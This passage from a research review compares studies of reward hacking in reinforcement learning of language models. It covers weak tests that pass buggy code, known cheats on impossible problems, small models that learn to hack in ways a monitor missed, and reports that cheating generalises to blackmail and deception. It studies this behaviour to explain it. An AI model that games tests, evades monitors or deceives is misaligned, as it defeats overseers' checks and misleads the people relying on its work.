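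In about 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every pass was false, so training pushed the model only towards wrong programs. This could have led to learned exploitation, but false passes did not become more common. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps to see whether more time would change this, and again found no growth. For one of them, the experiment was sensitive enough to make this result fairly convincing. For the other, it had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

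In other experiments, such as the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, exploitation clearly grew. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received reward for them and then used them more and more. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted consistent errors in the verifier. The effects ranged from slower progress to a collapse in performance, and depended more on the pattern of errors than on how common they were.

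Selection and learned exploitation overlap, because a model can only be rewarded for a hack it has tried. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help distinguish selection from learned exploitation. But the simple account of selection does not explain emergent misalignment. Blackmail never appears in a programming exercise, so training on such exercises cannot select it directly. It must become more likely because the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for cheating on tests and for misconduct elsewhere.

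### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Jose and Stastny | Vaid | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 billion parameters | Mostly GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Training | 24 steps | None | 400 steps, or 800 in the follow-up |
| Could correct code pass? | No | No | Yes |
| How wrong work passed | Known cheats, with hints in the prompt | Code written to satisfy a faulty test, against the rules | Ordinary bugs that the tests missed |
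| What the study tested beyond the original task | Blackmail, deception and other misconduct | Cheating on another problem | Skill on new programming problems |

Training length does not explain the difference, since misconduct appeared after 24 steps, while Zhang found little harm after 400. Steps can differ greatly in size, but Zhang's models trained long enough to improve at programming.

Size is a more plausible explanation, although it cannot account for everything. Some models in the GRAFT experiments were even smaller than Zhang's, and when training penalised detected hacks, they learned to hack in ways the monitor missed. Small models can therefore learn to exploit a reward. It is less clear whether they can also associate this with blackmail or deception, because a small model may represent the concept of cheating only vaguely.

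Whether correct work could earn the reward probably matters more. Zhang cites a theory of faulty verifiers by Rad and colleagues, which uses the quantity

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

According to the theory, wrong answers become more common in training when J is negative and die out when it is positive. Zhang's weak tests accepted most correct programs and rejected most wrong ones, so J was positive. On the impossible problems, no correct program could pass, so J became negative as soon as any cheat passed. A cheat such as ending the program early works on every problem, so each time it is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it on the others, whereas an ordinary bug is rewarded only on the task whose tests miss it.

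The third difference is whether the model could recognise that it was cheating. The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts, and the models had no indication that the tests had missed anything. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that this recognition matters for misconduct outside the task, but Zhang points out that the experiment with weak tests did not examine this mechanism. The experiment also did not measure deception or sabotage, so it cannot rule out that weak tests sometimes cause them.

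Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that even harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of satisfying its evaluator separately from doing the task. This fits the experiments in which models used a recognisable cheat, but not Zhang's, in which models collected false rewards throughout training without any sign of such a strategy. The experiments of Khalifa and colleagues fall in between. Hacking spread from their number game to ordinary programming problems, but this does not show that it leads to other kinds of misconduct.

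No study here varied only one of these differences. One could train the 70-billion-parameter model on Zhang's weak tests and then give it the blackmail and trading scenarios. If it behaved well, size alone would not be enough for false rewards to cause misconduct. Training Zhang's small models on impossible problems would show whether they learn to cheat when nothing else earns a reward, and whether they then behave worse elsewhere.
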